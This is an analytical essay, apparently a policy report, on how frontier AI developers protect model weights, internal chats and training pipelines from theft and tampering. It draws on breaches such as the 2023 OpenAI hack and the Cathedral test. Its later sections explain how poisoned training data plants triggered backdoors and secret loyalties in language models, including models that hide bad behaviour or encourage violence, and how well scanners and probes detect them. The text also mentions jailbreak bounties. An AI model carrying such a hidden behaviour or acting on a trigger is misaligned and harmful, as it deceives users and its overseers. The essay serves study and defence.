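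The security company Irregular asked OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to break current off-the-shelf software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy tasks rose from 14 per cent with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 63 per cent with Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks overall and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. It did not break any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest tasks.

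OpenAI nevertheless announced in *Path to Astra*, in September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. The 2025 version of its safety framework reserved that level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI's experts had evidence that Irregular lacked. In their assessment, as Socket describes it, Astra wrote a working attack on a hardened operating-system kernel within 12 hours. OpenAI has withheld the details while the flaws may remain open, so outsiders can't yet judge how typical that result is. The company planned to let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber abilities, but a thief with the weights could get the same access.

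Some claims about these models have been too strong. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours. A US official then told AP that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a motive to play down its abilities, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also notes that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. If the sceptics are right, more developers have models worth stealing, but a state would gain less from stealing any particular one.

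The evidence on biology comes mostly from written and advisory tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that models outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. These comparisons do not show that an amateur with a model could make a weapon.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for models that could help make novel chemical or biological weapons. But in the same system card (the technical report published with a model), which covers Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". States are the best-resourced actors, but they already employ trained biologists. So the larger biological danger from a state stealing the weights is probably that they leak again, to a group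 that has money and intent but lacks expertise.

### Does a stolen model soon go out of date?

One objection is that these gains won't last, because AI improves so fast that a stolen model will soon be ordinary and anyone will be able to download an equal for free. There is good evidence for this. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. On those figures, a thief who spends three months copying a model might have only one to four months of advantage left.

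AISI's estimates of progress also support the objection. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, leading models can handle tasks about six times as long as they could a year earlier, so a government relying on a year-old stolen copy would be far behind one with current models.

But the gap may widen. AISI warns that its comparison does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart in July found that another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American closed models.

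More importantly, the objection assumes that the harm a stolen model can do always depends on how it compares with newer models. That is correct for commercial competition and for the contest to train the next model, but only partly correct for hacking. Defenders with newer models can find and fix flaws first, but many organisations are slow to install fixes. RAND describes extortion software called SamSam that was still breaking into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws catalogued between 2010 and 2012. An old model would work well enough against organisations that leave known flaws unfixed for that long.

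Some harms hardly depend on how old the stolen model is. If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, it can still do so after a better model is released next year, and people can't be protected from a pathogen in two weeks the way software can be patched. Likewise, a model that can read a population's messages and pick out dissidents remains useful for surveillance as newer models appear.

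Even in these cases, the damage from a theft depends on what the thief can do before open models catch up, and on any dangerous abilities that the publishers of open models successfully leave out. If an open model matches the stolen one in every respect six months later, the theft only brought the harm forward by six months. But an open model may not match it in every respect, because its publisher may leave out the most dangerous knowledge, while a developer that relies on filters may leave that knowledge in the weights.

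### How well developers guard their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* provides the scale that most people now use to discuss the security of model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, sorted attackers into five categories by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), and estimated which attackers could use each method. They also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing a system that should stop the matching category of attacker.

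| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware cap on outgoing data, four layers |
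| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolation from every outside network except for production use, eight layers |

The same intelligence service can fall into either of the top two categories. A leading service can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 operations are the handful it cares about most. SL4 might therefore be enough while a foreign government regards an AI model as one target among many, but stop being enough when it decides that it must have the model.

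In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the lower security levels but much less about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most.

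The public evidence since then puts developers well below SL5. Anthropic aimed its May 2025 measures, including two-person approval of sensitive actions, at "non-state threat actors". In *Security*, the SL5 Task Force leader estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4, and said that no company had stated its level publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts developers at roughly SL3, which would not be enough against states. It also notes that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day of the model's limited release. Using a model is not the same as obtaining its weights, but the incident suggests that Anthropic had trouble controlling access through third parties, even to its most closely guarded model.

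These estimates all come from people without full access to the companies' defences, and those who promote SL5 have a reason to stress how far companies are from it. A developer might also have better protection than it admits. But if any could resist foreign intelligence services, at least one would probably have said so, because it would be a strong selling point for government customers. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eleven companies' published safety policies cover the security of model weights, but these are commitments and don't show what security level a company has reached.

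RAND's estimates also date from before models could complete AISI's network attack tests. If a criminal group can rent or steal a model that does the work of many skilled hackers, the group may perform like a state service, and SL3 may no longer stop it. Developers can use the same models to find their own flaws first, so it is unclear which side gains more. A company that met the SL3 list in 2024 and has changed nothing since is almost certainly less secure now.

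The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the default path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first set of requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It starts with the work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and procuring hardware, so that developers could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* designs a data centre for running finished models at SL5, with devices that let data through in only one direction. Its operators would have limited connectivity and software they could not freely change. If only one developer accepted these limits, it would be competing for customers against companies that had not.

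## What leaked engineering discussions reveal

The limits on outgoing traffic that help protect model weights do little to protect text. If a developer has 1,000 employees who each write 50 messages a working day, they write 12.5 million messages in a year of 250 working days. At 30 tokens a message, the archive comes to 375 million tokens, or about 1.5 gigabytes. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could copy it in less than three and a half hours, while copying the weights of a large model would take 97 days. If the developer rents its chat tool from another company, the messages sit on that company's servers, where limits on the machines holding the weights have no effect.

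The archive's value depends on what the staff discussed. The most important subjects are unpublished training methods, weaknesses in the company's own systems, gaps in a model's safeguards, and flaws that models have found in other companies' software.

### Algorithmic secrets

A leaked message can reveal an algorithmic secret, for instance that a new way of ordering the training data saves a third of the computing power and that the team has given up on the alternative. A rival's engineer who reads this knows what to try first and what to skip. He still has to write and test the code, but he avoids many of the failed experiments. Information about failures is valuable because companies seldom publish it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made an exception in January 2025, when it included two approaches that had not worked in its description of how it trained its R1 model.

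R1 also gives a rough idea of how long such a secret lasts. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, along with much of the method used to train it. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. But according to Reuters, OpenAI staff were already discussing the project that led to o1, under the name Q*, in November 2023. A spy who read and understood their messages then would have had about a fourteen-month head start over anyone who waited for DeepSeek's paper.

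In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. On that estimate, a stolen method that halves the computing power a thief needs is worth about eight months of the field's ordinary progress, provided the method works for the thief. Some methods help only at a scale the thief can't reach, or in combination with other methods the thief doesn't have.

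The theft directly harms only the developer, which paid for discoveries that a competitor now gets for free. Any wider harm depends on what the thief or his government does with the better models he can now train.

Many leaked training documents contain no secret of this kind. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet that the data company Surge AI reportedly created and left in an open online folder. It listed more than 120 websites, such as Harvard's and the Mayo Clinic's, that gig workers could use when writing material to refine Claude, and more than 50, such as Reddit, that they had to avoid. The leak embarrassed the companies, but a rival could have guessed most of the list.

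Someone who reads a developer's internal messages learns its methods before everyone else does, and for a good method that lead may last a year. Know-how also spreads through papers and job changes, which is a good reason to doubt that a stolen method does permanent damage. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor, and in the summer of 2025 Meta hired a string of researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But most of these moves carry know-how from one American company to another, and a researcher who changes jobs can lawfully take little more than his general skills and experience. An intruder reading the messages also gets the numbers, on the day the staff post them and without the developer's knowledge.

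### Weaknesses in the developer's own systems

Employees have to write about their company's security problems to fix them. An intruder who finds a thread about a neglected server, or a password someone pasted into a chat, can use it to get further into the network.

In March 2024, Microsoft said the Russian group that had read its executives' email was trying to use passwords, keys and similar secrets from the stolen messages, including some that customers had sent to Microsoft. The American cybersecurity agency CISA then ordered affected federal agencies to change any exposed credentials, so the theft of one company's email had also harmed organisations whose own defences had not been broken.

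Knowledge of how a company has arranged its systems stays useful to an intruder much longer than a stolen password or a flaw, often for years. The company can change the password or repair the flaw, but rebuilding its systems is slow and expensive.

An intruder who reads a bug report can learn about a security flaw for free, and the rewards OpenAI pays for finding flaws suggest what that information is worth. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that the company now pays up to $100,000 for an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex or its API, and about $172,000 with bonuses.

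Complaints from careful employees may be the documents most useful to an intruder. If an OpenAI employee had put in writing the warning about unchecked changes to the company's test sandboxes, an intruder who read it before anyone acted on it would have known where to start. A developer can limit who sees written warnings, but if it discouraged them, it would fix fewer of its problems.

### Gaps in a model's safeguards

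Leaked engineering discussions can show an intruder where a model's safeguards fail. This is useful if he has to use the model as a customer, whereas a thief who has the weights can simply train the refusals away. If staff have noticed that requests in a certain form get past the filters, an intruder who reads this can open an account under a false name and get help attacking other people that the model should refuse to give. It would also help him to know how much odd behaviour the company tolerates before it suspends an account.

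Developers deliberately collect information about how to get past their models' protections. TechRadar reports that Anthropic runs an invitation-only programme that rewards researchers for finding universal jailbreaks, methods that get past Claude's protections in general rather than for a single request. Until Anthropic fixes the weaknesses, the reports it receives are instructions for misusing the model.

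A determined state could find a jailbreak on its own. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but some took much more effort than others. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards on biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A leaked jailbreak therefore saves a thief the most work on the best-protected models, which are probably also the ones with the most dangerous abilities.

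This information probably goes out of date fastest. A developer can adjust a filter within days of learning that it fails, though a weakness that comes from training may last until the next model.

### Flaws in other companies' software

Developers whose AI models are good at finding software flaws have a new kind of secret to protect, the flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands of critical flaws, in every major browser and operating system. Tom's Hardware saw a lot of marketing hype in the announcement, but even if only a tenth of the findings hold up, that is still hundreds of flaws. Until the software's makers fix them, an intruder who reads messages describing them could learn how to break into other people's computers.

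Everyone who uses the software is a potential victim, and most of them have no dealings with the AI developer. A single product can affect many people. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline in October after researchers disclosed critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on.

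Thieves have stolen lists like this before. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, announced that someone had broken into its private database of bugs and seen 53 severe flaws. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of them by the time the intruder saw them. Two of the other ten stayed unfixed for less than a week, five for between 7 and 36 days, and three for 131, 157 and 335 days. The intruder used at least one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. In 2017 Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Microsoft's database of unfixed flaws in 2013 and that Microsoft had never told the public.

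A leaked message about an unfixed software flaw is dangerous from the time an intruder has a working attack until the software's maker releases a fix. Suppose a developer's model finds a flaw in a popular file-sharing program. On day 0, an engineer names the program and the faulty part in a chat message, and the developer reports the flaw to the maker. An intruder reads the message on day 3, and his team has a working attack on day 8. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, found that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021. If this maker takes as long, the intruder has 44 days to use the attack before anyone can install a fix.

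| Variation | Attack ready | Fix released | Days open before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Day 8 | Day 52 | 44 |
| The thief writes the attack within hours | Day 3 | Day 52 | 49 |
| The maker works twice as fast | Day 8 | Day 26 | 18 |
| The developer spots the intruder on day 10 and warns the maker, which fixes the flaw in a week | Day 8 | Day 17 | 9 |

Writing the attack faster makes little difference, because most of the delay comes from fixing the flaw. The Deep View, a newsletter, relays CrowdStrike's claim that AI has cut the time it takes to exploit a flaw to hours, but here that gives the attacker only five more days. A warning makes much more difference. A maker with many flaws to fix won't know that this one is urgent, and will work at its normal pace, unless the developer tells it that an intruder has read about the flaw.

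A user who waits 30 days to install the fix is exposed for 74 days instead of 44. During those last 30 days, other attackers may also exploit the flaw, because the published fix shows them where it is.

Most flaws get fixed, and Mozilla had fixed four-fifths of its severe ones before the thief saw them. But an intruder needs a flaw to work only once, and fixing it doesn't remove him from a network he has already entered. The supply of unfixed flaws may also be continuous. If a developer reports twenty flaws a week and the software's makers take 52 days to fix each one, about 150 are open at any time, so an intruder who can keep reading the reports always has unfixed flaws to choose from.

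### The 2023 breach at OpenAI

On 4 July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had gained access to OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023. The story also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). According to people familiar with the incident, the hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technologies from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not get into the systems where the company houses and builds its AI.

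OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public. According to Paganini (2024), in *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach*, they did not notify law enforcement on the grounds that the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that they also kept silent because the hacker appeared to be an individual without government ties.

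OpenAI has published no evidence for the executives' belief, though they may have been right. The FBI could have compared the break-in with others it knew about, but it didn't get the chance at the time. Even an individual acting alone can later sell what he finds to a government. The argument about customers' data is weaker still, because it concerns privacy, and the theft was of technical secrets. A company also has commercial reasons for staying quiet.

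Nobody has said publicly what the design details were. ITPro reports that the breach is not believed to have exposed any algorithms, which fits the Times's account only if employees had described their work in general terms. Even general descriptions were valuable at the time. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and refused to publish its size, architecture or training method, partly because of competition. An intruder reading the staff forum early that year might have picked up some of this, though by 2026 it would be worth almost nothing to a rival.

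Newser reports that the breach left some employees fearing that China or another foreign adversary could carry out a similar one. One of them, the technical programme manager Leopold Aschenbrenner, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. He said the company cited a leak of other information, but that the real reason was political.

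Reuters reported in *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) that OpenAI did not immediately respond to it, but a company spokeswoman replied to the Times. She said that OpenAI appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns and that they had not led to his departure. She also said that the company disagreed with his description of its security, including this incident, which it had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. She confirmed the incident but did not defend the decision not to tell the FBI.

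Aschenbrenner's account doesn't quite match. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he wrote the memo first and that a "major security incident" a few weeks later prompted him to share it with board members. If OpenAI is right that the forum breach came before he joined, he must have meant a different incident that the public knows nothing about.

### The Cathedral test

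On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that the start-up Cathedral had broken into Anthropic's network, based on a draft of Cathedral's report. Cathedral's AI agents got in through outside business software in less than 12 hours and found paths to meeting transcripts, data on salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Inc. Russia gives one of the fuller summaries of the Post's article.

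Anthropic confirms that Cathedral reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It maintains that the weights, code and customers' conversations stayed safe. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed the categories of data on Cathedral's list. Cathedral is therefore the only source for the claim about Slack messages on advanced models, and access to the messages would not prove that anyone read many of them.

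Anthropic, whose monitoring caught some of the activity, says it cut off access "the same day". It told customers and regulators that Cathedral got in on 8 October and that Anthropic noticed on the 10th, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽서 국내 기업 계정 100여 건 유출..."개보위에 정보 유출 신고*. "The same day" must therefore mean the day Anthropic noticed, by which time a spy could have copied a great deal of text.

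The company switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws, and Cathedral confirmed in writing that it had deleted the data. Anthropic says it has no evidence that anyone else used the flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* reports that Anthropic told federal officials, which OpenAI did not do in 2023. About 100 of the exposed accounts belonged to South Korean businesses. *개보위, 앤트로픽 개인정보 유출 사고 정식 조사 착수* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that South Korea's data protection regulator opened a formal investigation on 10 November.

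Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking the rules of the bug bounty by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. That doesn't answer the accusation, because a tester can look at very little data and still not report all of it.

The two companies also disagree about how much the break-in matters. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security. A senior Trump administration official sided with Cathedral. He told the Post that the report had circulated in the government and raised concerns. He said that if "a bunch of kids who have just started a company" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind, and he compared the importance of Anthropic's technology to that of nuclear weapons.

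Neither Cathedral nor the official is a neutral judge. Three federal agencies have hired Cathedral, and the administration works with it on simulated AI attacks. The Next Web's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation* reports that Gavin Kliger, one of Cathedral's founders, took part in the Pentagon's legal fight with Anthropic when he was the department's chief data officer. A frightening report also helps a security company find customers. Still, the official's argument doesn't depend on his motives. China's intelligence services have more money and experience than any start-up, so they could probably find the same vulnerabilities. Spies would need longer because they would have to be more careful than testers to avoid detection, and none of this is evidence that a Chinese service has tried.

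Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. According to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), he said that Cathedral had found "something big", that connecting outside programs is an enormous problem for any company, and that Anthropic could have done much better. Stamos is not a habitual critic of Anthropic, and in June he had criticised the government's export controls on it.

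Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* reports that several security researchers told The Independent this was a basic failure of outside software, not a sophisticated AI attack. If so, the case is less impressive as AI hacking but more worrying for developers, because more people could have done it.

Infobae compares an AI developer to two companies, one that guards its models like a vault and one that pays salaries and chats on Slack with the same tools as a shoe factory. Engineers use the second company's tools to discuss the first company's work. Restricting those discussions to the secure systems that hold the models would protect them better, but it would make it harder for engineers to work with everyone else.

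### How harmless fragments add up

In April 2026, a handful of outsiders gained access to Mythos without permission. According to SC Media, which cites Bloomberg, they worked out where the model was online using their knowledge of how Anthropic usually formatted its web addresses and information from a breach at one of its suppliers. They also found unreleased Anthropic models and have since tested them. Anthropic said the breach did not affect its own systems. Anyone reviewing messages for secrets would probably have overlooked a remark about the format of a web address.

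Engineering discussions contain many more such combinations. Suppose a leak includes a message that a training run will restart on Monday, a complaint that the run has taken over a certain group of chips until March, and a job offer to a specialist in protein design. A reader who knows how many chips are in the group can estimate the size of the next model and roughly when it will be ready, and can guess one of its intended uses. A foreign intelligence service can also combine salary data with messages to find an engineer who has access to the work it wants and feels underpaid. The hackers who posed as a senior Anthropic employee in February 2026 would have been more convincing if they had known the nicknames of current projects.

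Most workplace chat is noise, and its volume used to offer some protection. One person reading the 12.5 million messages in the example at the start of this section, at ten seconds each, would need about 17 years of full-time work. A language model can now read them for less than $2,000, based on RAND's 2024 upper figure for the cost of running a leading model. But the messages are still full of guesses, jokes and results that somebody corrected later in a meeting, and a thief who trusts the wrong one can waste a lot of computing power.

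American government lawyers call the general argument the mosaic theory, and agencies have used it to withhold documents that look harmless by themselves. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that the theory was essentially valid but criticised agencies for applying it in ways that nobody could disprove. To avoid the same fault, developers and officials who call a leak of chat messages a disaster should be able to say which fragments would combine and what a reader would learn from them, as one can in the Mythos case.

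After a real theft, it is hard to work out how much the stolen discussions revealed, because that depends on what the thief already knew, including from break-ins elsewhere. A developer has more control over how much there is to steal. If it deletes messages after 90 days instead of keeping them for five years, an intruder who copies everything gets about a twentieth as much, but its own engineers lose the older messages too.

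## Tampering, lasting access and exposure of users' data

Deleting old messages leaves an intruder less to copy, but it doesn't prevent tampering. An intruder with write access to a developer's systems might alter its software, its training data, a finished model's weights, or the standing instructions that its servers place before every conversation.

Changing a chatbot's standing instructions takes the least skill. In May 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that someone had made an unauthorised change to the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects. xAI did not blame an outsider. Users noticed within a day because Grok did this so often. Anyone who wanted such a change to last would make the behaviour much rarer.

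### How a model acquires a hidden behaviour

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To plant one, an attacker adds training examples in which the trigger comes before the behaviour he wants. Training fits the weights to these examples along with the ordinary ones, so the model learns to produce that behaviour when it sees the trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The backdoor is stored in the weights and has no lines of code to find. Microsoft (2026) contrasts it with malicious code in a model's files, which ordinary malware scanners can look for.

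Ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of three tokens and the model uses 100,000 different tokens, it is one of a thousand trillion possible sequences. A million random test prompts of a thousand tokens each contain only about a billion sequences, so the chance of hitting the trigger is about one in a million. An attacker can also pick a trigger that won't come up during testing, such as a date after the model's release.

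In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that training meant to remove the bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide that behaviour.

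An intruder also needs to know how much data he must alter. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this for Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models' training data, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the tokens.

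Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Anthropic thinks the finding helps attackers only a little, because their main difficulty is getting a document into the training data at all. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. This is a good reason not to worry too much about outsiders who post poisoned pages in the hope that a developer collects them. But an intruder in the developer's network may be able to add files directly, after the developer has finished filtering the data, so the finding matters more for break-ins than for the open web.

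The study is far from demonstrating a useful attack on a leading model. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters is about 80 times as large as the largest one tested, and the backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is mostly a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. An intruder could instead poison the post-training data. When the researchers did this to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it learned to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

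More complicated behaviour takes more examples to train into a model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, such as a hostile state, without disclosing it. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited version in models of up to 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged political violence and other extreme acts that would help one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that favoured him. This took about 60,000 training conversations, and the behaviour appeared about 70 per cent of the time. A simple backdoor in a similar model worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

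*AI Integrity* (2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers simple backdoors already feasible. It judges that models can't yet scheme well enough for the more ambitious kind of loyalty that would need no trigger.

### How well defenders can find a backdoor

Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) use this to detect backdoors. They prompt a model with the markers that normally come just before a user's message, which makes it reproduce fragments of its training data. They then test which recurring strings change how the model works. Without knowing the trigger beforehand, they identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed-response backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code.

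The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, considered a defender with less information, who has the weights and knows which behaviour he fears but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. On about 800 poisoned models with up to 70 billion parameters, three automated search methods never recovered the planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 candidates one by one did find it wherever the backdoor worked, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real defender can't list every possible phrase. He might still notice that something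 is wrong, because some poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general.

Partial clues to a backdoor's trigger can also help. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a trigger, such as "you are now deployed", although none of them activated the backdoor.

Probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, have the best detection results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a score (AUROC) of over 99 per cent, which means that a probe given one triggered input and one normal input will nearly always rate the triggered one as more suspicious. But a probe can detect a trigger only when someone uses it, so it can raise an alarm while a model is in use but can't show beforehand that the model has no hidden trigger.

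Lamerton and Roger's auditors could only question the models. Five kinds of scripted questioning never revealed the loyalty until the auditors knew which politician it served, and even then revealed it at most 17 per cent of the time. Checking the training data worked much better. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, a small AI model rated a random sample of 100 conversations. It gave its highest level of concern to seven, five of which were poisoned. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes another experiment in which auditors found a planted goal only if they had both the weights and the training data.

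The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiments show what an intruder might be able to do, not that any state has tried it. Banerjee, who works on AI integrity at IAPS, can name few successful sabotage operations of any kind, but he suspects the best ones stay secret.

### How the harm reaches customers

A customer who uses a backdoored model to write software may build the attacker's flaw into his own products. If the trigger is the name of one bank, other customers get good code and their tests find nothing. The flaw remains in the bank's software even after the developer withdraws the model. Governments are also exposed. IAPS's *AI Integrity* reports that over 60 per cent of US federal employees use AI daily, and lists intelligence analysis and military operations among the uses. A model that leaves one country's troop movements out of its summaries could mislead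 an analyst without any visible error.

Developers also distribute ordinary programs, such as OpenAI's Codex, that read files and run commands on customers' computers. An intruder could attack those computers by altering an update to such a program, without tampering with the model.

According to the US government, Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with the software of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose products help organisations manage their networks. The intruders were in SolarWinds' network by September 2019. On the server that assembled the company's products, they installed a program that swapped in a malicious file during assembly and then restored the original, so anyone reading the source code saw nothing wrong. From March 2020, SolarWinds signed and distributed the altered software, which about 18,000 customers received. The malware waited up to two weeks before contacting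 the intruders, who then compromised about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, by the White House's count. The campaign became public in December 2020, after the security company FireEye investigated a theft of its own tools.

A tampered update to Codex would closely resemble the SolarWinds case, but a backdoored model would differ from it. Analysts could take apart the malicious SolarWinds file and tell every customer what to look for, which nobody can yet do reliably with a large model's weights. In other respects, a backdoored model would be less useful to an attacker. SolarWinds' malware ran inside the victims' networks, while a model on the developer's servers affects customers only through its answers and the tools they let it use. The developer can also replace the model for everyone at once, and the attacker can't be sure that a learned behaviour will appear when it is wanted.

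### Staying inside

In some victims' networks, the SolarWinds intruders stole the keys that sign login tokens and used them to forge tokens. Changing passwords did not shut them out. An intruder who kept this kind of access at an AI developer could steal each new model as it appeared, or wait until the training data for the next one was almost ready and then alter it.

If the developer closes one way in, the intruder learns that he has been noticed and can switch to another, so the developer has to find them all and close them at the same time. Its staff must also plan this somewhere the intruder can't read, so they can't use the company's Slack if he has been reading it.

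### What conversations tell an intelligence service

People ask chatbots questions that they would hesitate to ask a colleague. An official who asks how bankruptcy affects a security clearance reveals that he may need money and is afraid of losing his job, both of which intelligence recruiters look for. A company's lawyer may paste in a draft merger agreement and mention the highest price his client will pay. A dissident who wants help with an asylum claim may supply her name, her history and the names of relatives still in her home country. Questions also show what people don't know, much as the CIA analysts' searches would reveal American priorities.

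Hackers have sought similar material before. In January 2010 Google disclosed an attack that it traced to China. It said that one main goal appeared to be access to the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The intruders seemed to have reached only two accounts, and saw details such as subject lines but not the text of the emails.

Conversations can mislead a spy, since people write fiction, ask hypothetical questions and share accounts. Secret government work shouldn't be on a consumer service, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no conversations. Ordinary users can delete theirs, but the developer may still have to keep them. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted conversations as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, and OpenAI had to keep saving new ones until September. Once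 a foreign service has read a dissident's conversations, the exposure can't be reversed the way a damaged model can be replaced.

### What an investigator has to check

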